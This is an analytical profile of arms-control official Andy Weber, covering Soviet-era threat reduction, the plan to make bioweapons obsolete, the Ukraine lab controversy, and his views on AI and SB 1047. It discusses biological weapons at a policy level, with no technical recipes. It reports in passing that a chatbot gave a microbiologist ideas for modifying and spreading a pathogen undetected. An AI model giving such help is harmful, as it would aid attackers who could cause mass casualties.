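# Andy Weber on biological weapons, artificial intelligence and nuclear risk

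## Weber's career and the idea of cooperative threat reduction

Andy Weber spent thirty years in the US government working to reduce the danger from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. From 2009 to 2014 he was Assistant Secretary of Defense for Nuclear, Chemical and Biological Defense Programs. He is now a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, a non-profit, nonpartisan think tank in Washington. In articles and interviews he argues for defences good enough to make biological weapons useless, for regulation of the most capable AI models, and for the elimination of nuclear-armed cruise missiles. He first became known for his work on a programme that paid former Soviet states to secure or destroy the weapons the Soviet Union had left behind.

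Weber started as a diplomat in Saudi Arabia, Germany, Kazakhstan and Hong Kong, and then advised the Office of the Secretary of Defense on threat reduction for 13 years, according to the Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre that later made him a fellow. In his Pentagon post, he was in charge of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which carries out threat reduction work abroad. He was also staff director of the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the Defense and Energy departments on the US nuclear stockpile, as Jacobson reported in *Weber Leaving as Chief of DoD Nuclear, Chemical, and Bio Defense Programs* (2014). The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review was conducted during his term. In October 2014 he moved to the State Department to help run the response to Ebola in West Africa.

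Weber has advised at least one company that could gain from the public spending on disease detection he calls for, though his interest in the subject long predates that role. A short biography, the Hertz Foundation's *Hon. Andy Weber*, lists him as an adviser to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that has sold pathogen monitoring, and to other unnamed companies, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. After leaving government, he was also head of global partnerships at Metabiota, a disease-surveillance company that had worked in Ukraine with Pentagon money.

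### Paying for disarmament

Cooperative threat reduction is the US programme, begun in 1991, that paid to secure and destroy weapons of mass destruction in the former Soviet Union, working with the countries that held them. It is also called Nunn-Lugar, after the senators who sponsored it, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. By then the US government feared a Soviet attack less than a loss of control over the weapons, and worried about unpaid guards, unemployed weapons scientists and buyers from Iran or North Korea. In a declassified cable from July 1994, published by the National Security Archive (2014), the US embassy reported that workers at two Russian nuclear weapons laboratories had gone three months without pay.

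Under an arms control treaty, governments promise each other to limit or give up certain weapons, and each does the work at home at its own expense. Disarmament by force needs no consent, as when the United Nations shut down Iraq's biological weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Cooperative threat reduction needs the host's consent, as a treaty does, but one side pays and sends engineers to work on a particular warehouse or factory. In practice the programme often helped countries carry out treaties. Lugar told Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, in November 1992 that $100 million to $200 million would be available for destroying silos and missiles. Ukraine seriously considered keeping the warheads on its soil, and Weber credits diplomacy backed by Nunn-Lugar money with persuading it not to.

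### Project Sapphire

Weber made his reputation with an operation involving highly enriched uranium that the Soviet Union had made as fuel for its Alfa submarines and then abandoned at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan. Highly enriched uranium has a raised share of the isotope uranium-235, and at about 90 percent uranium-235 it can be used directly in a bomb.

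Weber arrived at the new US embassy in Almaty in the summer of 1993. His car mechanic, Slava, asked whether he would be interested in buying some uranium. Scams were common. Sellers would show a sample of less than a gram and promise more, and US intelligence watched them try this on Libya and Iran. Weber said he would like to know more. Slava's introduction led him to Vitaly Mette, the plant's director, and months of dinners, vodka and a hunting trip followed. Weber told Statecraft in *How to Secure Weapons-Grade Uranium* that he shot a moose on the trip but learned nothing specific about the uranium. In December, a former KGB border guard took him for a walk in a snowy courtyard and slipped him a folded note from Mette that read "600 kg, U-235, 90%".

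In *Project Sapphire* (2022), Togzhan Kassenova, a historian of Kazakhstan's nuclear policy, gives a different account of how the deal began. She writes that Kazakhstan was checking its nuclear sites before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it would renounce nuclear weapons. Its leaders decided at the highest level to offer the uranium to the United States, and they deliberately chose an informal channel. Mette met Weber in September 1993 and saw the US ambassador, William Courtney, later the same day. Weber says it felt like a black-market deal, which he and Courtney had to steer into a government channel. Both accounts can be true, since Weber may not have known who was backing Mette. But if Kassenova is right, Weber's patience with a plant director mattered less than the government's earlier decision to sell.

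Washington did not act for a month after the note. In February 1994 Weber and Courtney saw Nazarbayev privately at Blair House, the US president's guest house in Washington, and he agreed to let Weber and one technical expert inspect the plant. The expert was Elwood Gift, an engineer from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In March the two men found a storeroom with an antique-looking padlock and one guard with a pistol. Inside, steel buckets stood well apart on a plywood platform, because too much of the metal in one place can start a chain reaction. They sampled buckets at random and measured the enrichment on the spot. American laboratories later analysed the samples further. Courtney's cable to Washington mentioned that a good padlock protected the material, and that detail got attention.

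The Energy Department still objected, mainly on the grounds that buying the uranium would create a market for more, much as ransom encourages kidnapping. Weber replied that anyone selling such material ought to come to the United States first. The ransom argument has some force in general, but it fits this case badly because the seller was a government with one leftover stock and no plans to make more. Other officials wanted Russia to take the uranium back, until the Russian leadership told Vice President Al Gore that the Americans could have it.

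Both governments considered secrecy the material's best protection. Only three people in Kazakhstan's government, including Nazarbayev, took part in the early talks. In Washington, someone on the National Security Council staff leaked the story to a *New York Times* reporter, but the paper held it in return for an exclusive. Kassenova, citing the military's after-action report, writes that civilian technicians on the American team also chatted about classified details in the hotel lobby and on open telephone lines.

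Thirty-one Americans packed the uranium between 14 October and 11 November 1994, working twelve hours a day, six days a week. They travelled to the plant before dawn and left after dark. They handled 2,200 kg of material, much of it containing toxic beryllium, and filled 448 shipping containers. The convoy left for the airport at about three in the morning, in sleet and on black ice. Weber rode in the lead vehicle, afraid that he would have to make a satellite call to report that a truck had gone into the Irtysh river. At the airport the de-icing equipment could not reach the tails of the C-5 transport planes, so the crew borrowed a ladder truck from the town fire brigade. The planes flew non-stop to Delaware, refuelling three or four times in the air, on the longest flight a C-5 had made at the time. From there the uranium went by road to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and was eventually diluted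 and used as fuel for power stations.

The accounts differ on the number of aircraft, the dates and the weight of the uranium. According to the National Security Archive, two aircraft carried the uranium and the team out on 20 and 21 November. Kassenova gives three aircraft over two days. *Project Sapphire*, by the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, also gives three but dates the end of the removal to 18 November. RFE/RL gives the weight as 581 kg, which the other accounts round to 600.

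Estimates of the number of bombs vary more. Weber told Wiblin and Harris, in *Andy Weber on rendering bioweapons obsolete* (2021), that Iran would have had enough uranium for "several dozen". He told The Astana Times, in *Project Sapphire*, that it was a couple of dozen. Kassenova and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) both give 20. The estimates probably differ because they assume different bomb designs. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kg of uranium-235 per device, which gives about 21 bombs. Three dozen bombs would have less than 17 kg of metal each, which would require a more efficient design than a beginner would build. The lower figure seems safer to quote.

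It is harder to say how close Iran came to getting the uranium. The Americans found crates of beryllium at the Ulba plant that were addressed to Tehran but never sent, and RFE/RL treats them as supporting the fear that Iran could have acquired the uranium. Beryllium can be used in warheads, so the crates suggest that Iran was trying to buy materials from the plant, but they are not evidence that anyone had offered it the uranium.

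Two smaller operations later followed the same pattern, and the details come from Weber. In Georgia, a research reactor held fresh fuel rods of highly enriched uranium, and an assassination attempt on President Eduard Shevardnadze convinced the Americans not to wait. Weber spent about a month in Tbilisi with 50 US Marines and an Energy Department team. He recalls that the biggest obstacle was the State Department, which did not want the Marines to carry arms. Moldova had inherited a fleet of MiG-29 fighters wired to carry nuclear weapons, and Iran wanted to buy them. The United States bought all 21 first, along with 507 air-to-air missiles, the spare parts and the manuals, and flew everything out over nearly three weeks. Weber readily acknowledges that the Pentagon also wanted to look at the technology.

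### The biological weapons sites

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspection system. Weber wants it strengthened and has complained that its support unit employs only four people. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Weber estimates that at its height the programme had 50 or 60 facilities and 40,000 to 50,000 scientists and engineers. Western governments began to grasp its scale only in 1989, when a defector reached Britain. Weber calls this late discovery the greatest Western intelligence failure of the Cold War. There had been a hint in 1979, when a worker at a military site in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter properly and anthrax drifted over the city, killing people there.

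The Soviet Union built what Weber describes as the world's largest biological weapons factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. In wartime it was to produce 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in about eight months, for weapons aimed at the United States. Kazakhstan's government let Weber visit in secret in 1995. The engineers and scientists who had run the factory then dismantled it themselves, under direct contract to the US Defense Department, and the site is now a green field. When they had finished the main fermentation building, they asked to dismantle another.

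VECTOR, a virology institute in Siberia, had developed smallpox, Ebola and Marburg viruses as weapons. Sensitive intercepts showed Iran seeking its pathogens and techniques and inviting its scientists to teach in Tehran. Weber thought that a formal protest to Moscow, the usual response, would endanger the intelligence source and achieve little, because Moscow had so little control over the country. He went instead to VECTOR's director, Lev Sandakhchiev, whom he already knew and whose chief worry was paying his staff. Weber told him that VECTOR could either go on dealing with Iran or do paid, peaceful research with American and European scientists and get help securing its pathogen collection. Sandakhchiev chose the research, against his government's policy, for about $3 million in assistance. Weber says that US intelligence confirmed the break with Iran.

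### Why it worked, and where it stopped

Weber's explanation is that the programme dealt directly with the engineers and security forces who guarded the weapons and felt responsible for them, and that it gave weapons scientists a way to earn a living in their own towns. He also cites respect between the old adversaries. He says the Stepnogorsk staff had taken great pride in their factory and felt some regret, but were short of money. By his account, they came to accept dismantling it after learning that the Soviet weapons programme was illegal and that the Americans had no equivalent.

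Stepnogorsk and VECTOR fit Weber's account well, but Sapphire fits it only in part. Kassenova attributes Sapphire's success to Kazakhstan's decision to be a non-nuclear state, Russia's indifference to the uranium, American willingness to improvise and, above all, trust between the American and Kazakh governments. In her account, the custodians were messengers. In all three cases, the national government was either willing to cooperate, as in Kazakhstan, or too weak to interfere, as in Russia in the 1990s. Weber's account does not emphasize this condition. Approaching a laboratory director directly is much less likely to work where the government is unwilling and strong enough to interfere.

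Russia soon became such a state. Even while it was cooperating, it never let the Americans into three military biological facilities, including the Sverdlovsk site, and Weber suspects that weapons work continues there. President Putin broke off the wider relationship in 2012, and the Americans lost the knowledge that came from having people there. The Pandora Report (2026), George Mason University's biodefence newsletter, describes a new laboratory of the highest containment level at a Russian military virology site that has worked with Ebola, Marburg and smallpox. Defensive research also needs such a laboratory, so the building does not by itself prove that Russia is developing weapons. Without visits, outsiders have little evidence of what work is done there.

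Weber acknowledges two other weaknesses. When he and his colleagues briefed a US commission on the VECTOR deal, former congressman Dave McCurdy said that it was the work of entrepreneurs inside government and that nobody could turn it into a formula. Weber thinks he was right. Prevention is also hard to measure because, he says, "you can't prove a negative". It is possible to count the weapons that the programme helped eliminate, such as Russia's 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, which were destroyed under international supervision, but not the bombs that Iran did not build. Weber says that the Pentagon tries to cut the programme's budget every year because prevention competes with aircraft carriers and fighters for funding.

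The Nunn-Lugar methods did prove useful in Syria, where the Pentagon applied them during a war. It had paid for a neutralisation plant that fitted into shipping containers before anyone knew whether Syria would give up its chemical weapons. Weber expects that North Korea might be even less cooperative if it ever opened up.

### The charge over laboratories in Ukraine

The programme's biological branch has worked in Ukraine since 2005, under an agreement between the Pentagon and the Ukrainian health ministry. It has spent about $200 million on 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites. The DTRA, the Pentagon agency that runs it, says the aims are to secure collections of pathogens and to help Ukraine detect and report outbreaks. On 6 March 2022, days into its invasion, Russia said it had caught Ukraine hurriedly destroying traces of a Pentagon-funded military biological programme.

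Weber had already answered an earlier form of the accusation. In an email of 28 February to FactCheck.org, quoted in *Social Media Posts Misrepresent U.S.-Ukraine Threat Reduction Program* (2022), he wrote that the Defense Department "has never had a biological laboratory in Ukraine". The department had given technical support to Ukrainian public health laboratories. He compared the story to the KGB's fabrication that HIV came from an American military laboratory. He said on television, as reported in Mediaite's *Ukraine Bio-Labs Expert Rips ‘Stooges of President Putin’ at Fox News*, that destroying samples was prudent for laboratories that feared attack. The World Health Organization gave Ukraine the same advice. Biologists who read the documents Russia offered as proof told The Intercept (2022) that the collections described in them were fairly harmless and meant for public health research.

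The matter resurfaced in June 2026, when the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, made new allegations. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026) sets out her claims that officials had concealed US funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine, and that some had made pathogens more dangerous in "gain-of-function" research. She did not call them weapons laboratories. However, the funding was already public. Reason's *Tulsi Gabbard's Not-So-Shocking Revelation of U.S.-Funded Veterinary Biolabs in Ukraine* (2026) cited a Pentagon fact sheet from March 2022 and traced her table of projects to a contractor's report openly published in 2019. The Pandora Report judged that nothing in the four slides she released supported her allegations. None of this contradicts Weber's statement about who owned and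 ran the laboratories, which belonged to Ukraine although the United States paid to improve them.

Weber has an interest in this dispute, however. Russia's charge also named Metabiota, which trained Ukrainian laboratory staff as a Pentagon subcontractor. When McCarthy (2022) checked the claim for PolitiFact, Weber called the company's work "very positive, legitimate and important to global health". The article gave his Pentagon and think-tank titles but did not mention that he had worked for Metabiota. He was also overseeing the Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 2013, when it brought the company in. Robert Pope, the director of the cooperative threat reduction programme, told McCarthy that nobody had directed the agency to hire any company, and he described Metabiota's work much as Weber did. Even so, readers in 2022 should have been told about Weber's connection to the company.

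## Making biological weapons obsolete through early warning and fast vaccines

Weber's main proposal on biological weapons since he left office is that the United States and its allies should become so good at spotting and stopping infectious disease that nobody would gain much by spreading it on purpose. Unlike cooperative threat reduction, this does not require other governments to let foreign engineers in, which neither North Korea nor today's Russia will do. The Council on Strategic Risks set up a programme for the idea, called Making Bioweapons Obsolete. Its first workshop took place in August 2019 at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, a few months before COVID-19 appeared. Weber said in Sandia's *Can the US make bioweapons obsolete?* that the country needed a "moonshot-level, inspirational goal" for biological threats.

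### The argument for denial

Weber argues that a biological weapon is just an infectious disease spread deliberately, so whatever stops the disease also makes the weapon less effective. With enough money, he says, health authorities could detect any outbreak early and quickly produce drugs and vaccines against it. Attackers would then have less reason to use biological weapons, and governments less reason to build them, because they would expect the target to contain the outbreak. He told Wiblin and Harris in 2021 that "we're not there yet", but that the science now makes it possible.

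Strategists call this deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to achieve its aim. Deterrence by punishment means threatening retaliation instead, and the United States has traditionally treated its nuclear weapons as a deterrent to biological attack. Weber told a House subcommittee in December 2021 that such threats "are just not credible", because no country believes the United States would carry them out (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *Biosecurity for the Future*, 2023). In *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*, Parthemore and Weber (2021) urge Washington to drop the nuclear threat and declare that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. (Christine Parthemore is the Council's chief executive and Weber's former adviser at the Pentagon.) Punishment also requires identifying the attacker, which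 may be impossible if the attacker passes the outbreak off as natural.

Weber's favourite precedent is smallpox, for which the United States stockpiled enough vaccine after 2001 to cover every American. According to Weber and Teran (2021), this turned an apocalyptic threat into "a mere logistics and distribution challenge". Parthemore and Weber also cite the Able Response exercises of 2011 to 2015, in which American and South Korean officials rehearsed their response to a North Korean biological attack, partly to make Pyongyang doubt the value of launching one. These examples show that a government can prepare for a known agent, but they are weaker evidence that preparation deters attacks, since nobody had attacked the United States with smallpox before the stockpile existed either.

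Experts at the 2019 workshop disagreed on this point. According to *A Summary of Workshop Discussions* (Singh, Parthemore and Weber, 2020), some thought a plausible defence might be enough to deter an attack. Others replied that attackers may not reason logically, or may use the weapons in desperation whether or not they expect them to work.

### Whom Weber wants to deter

Weber thinks the threat is probably greater than it was in the 1980s, even though the Soviet programme was far larger than anything known today, because the tools for altering pathogens have become easier to use and more precise. North Korea worries him most. He says it has an advanced programme and is more likely to use biological weapons than nuclear ones, since a nuclear strike would obviously come from North Korea and would end the regime. He says its agents could secretly release a pathogen wherever the country has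 diplomats, and he points to the killing of Kim Jong-un's half-brother in Malaysia with the nerve agent VX as a sign of what the regime is willing to do. He believes Russia continues parts of the Soviet programme on a smaller scale. He is more tentative about China, citing "some concerns" and its very large investments in biotechnology with both civilian and military uses.

His ranking is close to the official one. Members of Congress at the 2021 hearing cited State Department findings that North Korea and Russia had offensive programmes, and that the United States could not tell whether China had ended its old one. Outsiders should still treat such suspicions with some care. The introduction to Paxton (2024), an essay in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, cites a study which found that 18 of the 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since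 1915 probably never had a programme.

Weber also fears that COVID-19 taught governments how much damage a disease can do. In *Biodefense Blind Spot*, the physician Junaid Nabi (2026) thinks the pandemic strengthened the taboo against using disease as a weapon. Neither names a government that changed its plans.

### The tools

An ordinary diagnostic test detects one pathogen or a few. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, whether from a patient's throat or a city's sewage, and a computer compares the fragments with databases of known organisms. Weber said in 2021 that a laboratory could check a sample for 300 pathogens and for unknown viruses within 24 hours. He expects the machines to become small enough for people to test themselves at home each morning by breathing into a tube.

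Most unfamiliar fragments are harmless, so the system needs a way to pick out the dangerous ones. Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at MIT who testified alongside Weber, proposed looking for fragments that become more common at an exponential rate, as the genes of any spreading pathogen must. The method requires no prior knowledge of the pathogen. Esvelt estimated that a network covering airports and other travel hubs would cost less than $1 billion a year. Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease doctor at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to start with hospital patients with undiagnosed pneumonia or sepsis. He pointed out that doctors missed the first COVID-19 cases in Wuhan, which were mixed in with influenza cases.

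One laboratory may see only a few odd cases, so Weber wants countries to pool their results in a live map of disease, modelled on the US Weather Service. Parthemore and Weber write that the Pentagon's work with foreign laboratories helped identify the first COVID-19 case outside China. But a shared map depends on governments choosing to report, and their countries can suffer for doing so. At the hearing, Representative Andy Levin said South Africa seemed to have been penalised for promptly announcing a new variant.

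The next step is a vaccine that manufacturers can adapt to new diseases. An mRNA vaccine carries, inside a droplet of fat, genetic instructions for making a protein from the pathogen's surface. The recipient's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to attack it. To target a new disease, the manufacturer changes the instructions and keeps most of the production process. Weber says the Pentagon invested in such "platform" technologies because Soviet scientists had engineered pathogens, so American troops might face a hybrid virus that was not on any threat list.

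Weber also wants to spread production out. He has described a machine the size of a glove box, then in development, that would make millions of doses in days without living cells, and vaccine patches that people could receive by post. This was the least proven part of his plan in 2021. Factories are also hard to keep open between emergencies. Participants at the 2019 workshop recalled that the US government had helped to create vaccine plants that later closed or were taken over by foreign companies. Weber proposes keeping factories in use by making everyday products, such as vaccines against the common cold, if scientists can develop them.

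### COVID-19 against his timetable

Weber wants to have a countermeasure against any new pathogen "in days — or a month at the most". COVID-19 is his main evidence that this is achievable.

| Step | Date | Days after the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists in China publish the virus's genome | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna ships the first vials for a trial | 24 February 2020 | 44 |
| The first volunteer receives a dose | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
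| US regulators authorise the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 11 December 2020 | 335 |
| US regulators authorise the Moderna vaccine | 18 December 2020 | 342 |

Weber told Wiblin and Harris that trials began a little over a month after the sequence appeared. The vials were shipped at about that time, but the first injection came three weeks later. More importantly, Moderna designed its vaccine within days, and nearly all the remaining time went on testing, manufacturing and review, so faster design would save very little time. Esvelt suggested merging the first two phases of trials in a severe pandemic, and deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers to see quickly whether the vaccine worked. Weber prefers to invest in better ways of predicting safety and effectiveness, such as human organ tissue on a chip, but these would have to become good enough to replace much of the human testing.

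In his testimony, Weber spoke of having vaccines in 100 days or less. The 2022 National Biodefense Strategy also aims for vaccines within 100 days, more than three times his upper limit of a month. If the United States had met that target for COVID-19, vaccination would have begun around 20 April 2020, after the virus had spread around the world.

Delivery takes time too. In February 2021 Americans were receiving almost 2 million doses a day. At that rate, giving 330 million people one dose each takes about five and a half months. Weber and Teran acknowledge that some people will also refuse vaccination. Weber's best reply is that vaccines are only one layer of the defence. South Korea developed a COVID-19 test in two weeks, and testing, isolation and contact tracing can hold back an outbreak until a vaccine arrives. Esvelt would rely on vaccines even less. He noted that there is still no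 HIV vaccine, and would first fund comfortable, highly protective breathing equipment for essential workers, which would work against any airborne pathogen. Weber also mentions better masks, but gives them much less weight.

### Where denial is weakest

Anthrax fits the argument badly. It does not spread from person to person, so there is no chain of infection to break, and samples would not show the sustained exponential growth that Esvelt's method is designed to detect. Weber estimates that one kilogram, released as an aerosol over a crowded city, could kill a million people. The victims would inhale the spores at the start, so a vaccine designed afterwards would come too late for most of them. Parthemore and Weber recommend vaccinating widely, stocking antibiotics and protective equipment, and planning how to use them quickly. This is reasonable for ordinary anthrax, but it is the older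 approach of stockpiling against a known agent, and it would be less effective against a strain engineered to resist antibiotics. Parthemore and Weber also count on "the risk of retaliation" to discourage an anthrax attack, so their strategy still depends partly on punishment.

Singh and colleagues suggest that a powerful state might prefer a small, covert attack that stays below the threshold for a response. Some workshop participants thought fast treatment would deter such attacks even if nobody could identify the attacker, while others considered identification critical, especially against states and their proxies. Denial has an advantage here because a vaccine protects people no matter who released the pathogen. But the programme aims to prevent mass casualties, so a government that wanted only to make a few hundred people ill and spread confusion might still find the weapon useful.

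Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has a more basic objection, which Paxton and Jaime Yassif summarise in their introduction to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection. She argues that defences against biological weapons are generally weak, and that relying on denial while they are weak may encourage states and terrorists to seek the weapons. She would rather stress how much such weapons cost to develop and how little they return. Parthemore and Weber agree that the claim needs investment to be credible, but they also want American leaders to announce now that the tools exist. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley seems right on this point. By Parthemore and Weber's count, more than 650,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by September 2021, although the country had many of the necessary capabilities from the start. An adversary would probably judge the United States more by that record than by a declaration.

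Wiblin asked Weber what would stop an attacker from releasing a disease in a poor country, where it could spread widely before anyone noticed. Weber proposed building the same capabilities everywhere. He cited the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership begun in 2014 that had grown to more than 70 countries and organisations, and said poor countries would benefit most day to day because they suffer most from infectious disease. Paying for this is difficult. Yassif told the House hearing that most countries had set aside no money for pandemic preparedness, and she proposed an international fund of at least $10 billion a year. Even rich allies have gaps in their preparations. Weber and Teran noted in 2021 that South Korea's soldiers were not vaccinated against smallpox or anthrax.

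Nabi criticises the first premise, that defence against disease and defence against weapons are the same job. He accepts that combining them once made sense, but argues that it no longer does, because AI can now help an attacker design a weapon to get past the defences. American health agencies look for variants of known pathogens in patient samples, and the stockpile holds treatments for predictable diseases, so an attacker could choose an agent that evades both. Detecting a deliberate attack also requires monitoring orders for synthetic DNA and purchases of laboratory equipment, which is not a public health agency's job. He adds that the 2022 strategy does not discuss how to identify an attacker.

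Part of Nabi's criticism does not apply to Weber's version of the plan. Because an enemy might engineer something new, Weber wants vaccines that manufacturers can retarget and sequencing that does not depend on a list of known pathogens. But Nabi is right that neither tool would reveal a plot before the release or show who was behind it. Weber had reason to expect this criticism, because in 2020 he and his fellow organisers warned that discussion of biological threats tends to shift to natural disease "simply because they are ever-present", and that not every defence against natural disease works against a weapon. They recommended that the next workshop concentrate on man-made threats. Weber's later appeals for money still rely heavily on the promise of ending pandemics, and even colds, perhaps because that is easier to sell to Congress.

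### The Convention and dangerous research

Besides defence, Weber wants every country to join the Biological Weapons Convention, and wants the treaty to gain either some form of inspection or more openness about high-containment laboratories. Inspection would be difficult. Tristan Volpe, a contributor to Paxton's collection, finds that biotechnology is so widespread in civilian life, and its military uses so hard to tell apart from civilian ones, that it falls into a "dead zone" for verifiable agreements. Openness is a more modest aim and probably a more realistic one.

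In *Pandemic Shows Need for Biological Readiness* (2021), Weber urged President Biden to address the Convention's members and the World Health Assembly together in Geneva, and to host the first of a series of biosecurity summits modelled on Barack Obama's nuclear security summits. Biden held a summit on COVID-19 that year instead. Weber also supported negotiating a pandemic treaty. The World Health Organization's members adopted one in May 2025, but without the United States, which had announced it was leaving the organisation.

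Weber is also wary of some research done in the name of preparedness, such as a gain-of-function project in which Dutch scientists with American funding made a dangerous influenza virus spread between ferrets. He says that in the 1980s his colleagues would have called this biological weapons research. The comparison is more accurate for the techniques than under the law, since the Convention allows work for protective and peaceful purposes. Esvelt objects that identifying viruses able to cause pandemics, and publishing the results, gives a weapon to anyone who can assemble a virus from mail-order DNA, which he guessed a third of his own laboratory could do. He sees little benefit in such research, because scientists can now design an mRNA vaccine in a day once a virus appears. Adalja's testimony suggests a limit to that argument, because earlier work on the related SARS and MERS viruses had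 already shown COVID-19 vaccine designers which protein to target.

This concern shaped Weber's view of where COVID-19 came from. In early 2021 he estimated about a 50 percent chance that it began with an infection in a Wuhan laboratory. His reasons were that nobody had found an intermediate animal host, that the Wuhan Institute of Virology was doing gain-of-function work on bat coronaviruses, and that China had withheld laboratory records. He called the claim that China had released the virus as a weapon "nonsense."

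Later official assessments have not settled the question. In August 2021 four US intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards a natural origin with low confidence, while the FBI favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence. The Energy Department came to favour a laboratory accident in 2023, and the CIA did so in January 2025, both with low confidence. In June 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but said it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not supplied the data it requested. Weber's even odds still look defensible, though his argument relies more on missing evidence than on direct evidence of an accident.

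### The money, and how far the plan had come by 2026

Weber told Wiblin and Harris that about $20 billion a year, split between the Pentagon and the health department, could solve the problem in roughly a decade. That is under 3 percent of the $750 billion defence budget he compared it with. As assistant secretary he had overseen about $1 billion a year for biological defence, which he thought should rise at least tenfold. The Council calls the plan "10 plus 10 over 10", for a total of $200 billion over ten years. In early 2021 the plan gave each department $10 billion a year. By the December hearing Weber was describing the split as $10 billion a year against biological weapons and $10 billion a year for global health security and pandemic prevention.

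Annual funding for the Pentagon's Chemical and Biological Defense Program fell from a peak of $2.2 billion in 2006 to under $1.4 billion in 2021, according to Defense News' *After COVID, are billions in biodefense needed to deter adversaries?* (2021). The Council wanted it raised to between $6.5 billion and $7 billion. Biden's first budget proposed cutting the programme that works with foreign laboratories by nearly 45 percent, but the House restored the money.

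ASPR (2026), the federal health department's preparedness office, estimates that medical countermeasures will require $66.9 billion from 2025 to 2029, and expects a shortfall of $33.5 billion if funding stays at the level proposed for 2026. That would mean spending less than $7 billion a year on a central part of Weber's plan, against an estimated need of more than $13 billion. ASPR did not account for competing priorities when estimating the need, so its figure is generous.

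Progress on the tools has been uneven. In its *Biodefense Budget Breakdown* (2023), the Council on Strategic Risks welcomed the start of a shift towards methods that work against any pathogen, and a new requirement for annual exercises. In 2022 the government created ARPA-H, a health research agency much like one Weber had proposed, but without the joint Pentagon sponsorship he wanted. In August 2025, however, the health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, which weakened the technology his timetable most depends on. CGSR (2026) reported that many experts at a 2026 workshop at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory judged the country more vulnerable to biological threats than ever.

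The Pentagon has meanwhile taken up deterrence. In March 2026 Robert Kadlec, who had led a session at the 2019 workshop and now holds a post much like Weber's old one, gave the keynote at the launch of a framework for deterring biological weapons (Tune, 2026, *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*). Denial is less central to current thinking than it is to Weber's. DiEuliis and Giordano (2026), in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, call denial a staple of defence but insufficient by itself, because states can hide weapons work inside legitimate science and investigators often struggle to trace an attack. At Harvard, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, combine detection and rapid response with tracing attackers, screening DNA orders and controls on AI models.

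## Artificial intelligence and biological risk

Weber has also backed controls on AI models, but his known statements on AI are few and brief, and none makes a full argument like the one he makes for vaccines and early detection. The earliest are about AI's benefits. In 2021 he said AI could speed up drug discovery. That September, Parthemore and Weber wrote that machine learning and AI were helping to make it realistic to identify a pathogen quickly by sequencing and to track its spread. Their article does not mention AI as a danger.

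Weber later signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published in 2023. It calls for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Parthemore and Esvelt also signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not explain how AI might cause extinction, so Weber's signature does not show which danger he has in mind.

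He said more on *Hunting Weapons of Mass Destruction with Andy Weber*, an episode of The Steady State's podcast hosted by two former CIA officers. The episode is undated but probably from 2026, because he mentions that eight years have passed since the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. One host described a newspaper article reporting that a chatbot had told David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, how someone might modify a pathogen, spread it and escape blame. Some of the suggestions were new to Relman. Weber vouched for him as level-headed and "not an alarmist", but offered no evidence of his own about what chatbots can do.

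Weber told The Steady State that AI adds to the threat in two ways. It makes instructions available to more people, including some who would misuse them, and it lets the few countries with biological weapons programmes make more precise weapons with tailored effects. He named those countries as Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. He had been more tentative about China in 2021, and he did not explain the change.

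Weber spent the most time on the threat from states. He said that if China wanted to slow American forces heading for Taiwan, it could secretly release a hard-to-trace agent, designed to make people ill without killing them, at US bases in Japan, Guam or Hawaii. His own strategy of denial works least well against small, deniable attacks like this. He was still hopeful, because the same tools can be used for defence.

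### SB 1047 and the theft of models

In August 2024 Weber endorsed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In a statement quoted in The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California’s AI bill threatens US innovation*, he warned of "the theft of a powerful AI system from a leading lab by our adversaries". He said developers needed to take significant cybersecurity precautions, and that he was glad the bill helped to establish them.

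Weber's statement does not mention biological weapons or the help a model might give someone making them, though other supporters of the bill stressed such help. Model theft could increase that risk, although Weber did not make this argument in his statement. A company can make its model refuse dangerous requests and can watch for misuse, but a thief with a copy can remove the refusals and use the model unobserved.

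SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether these models could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone create a biological weapon, and take reasonable steps to prevent such harm. They would also have had to secure the models against theft, keep the ability to shut down any model still in their possession, and send statements of compliance to the state's attorney general. Violations could have led to lawsuits and civil penalties. The bill did not require a licence before release.

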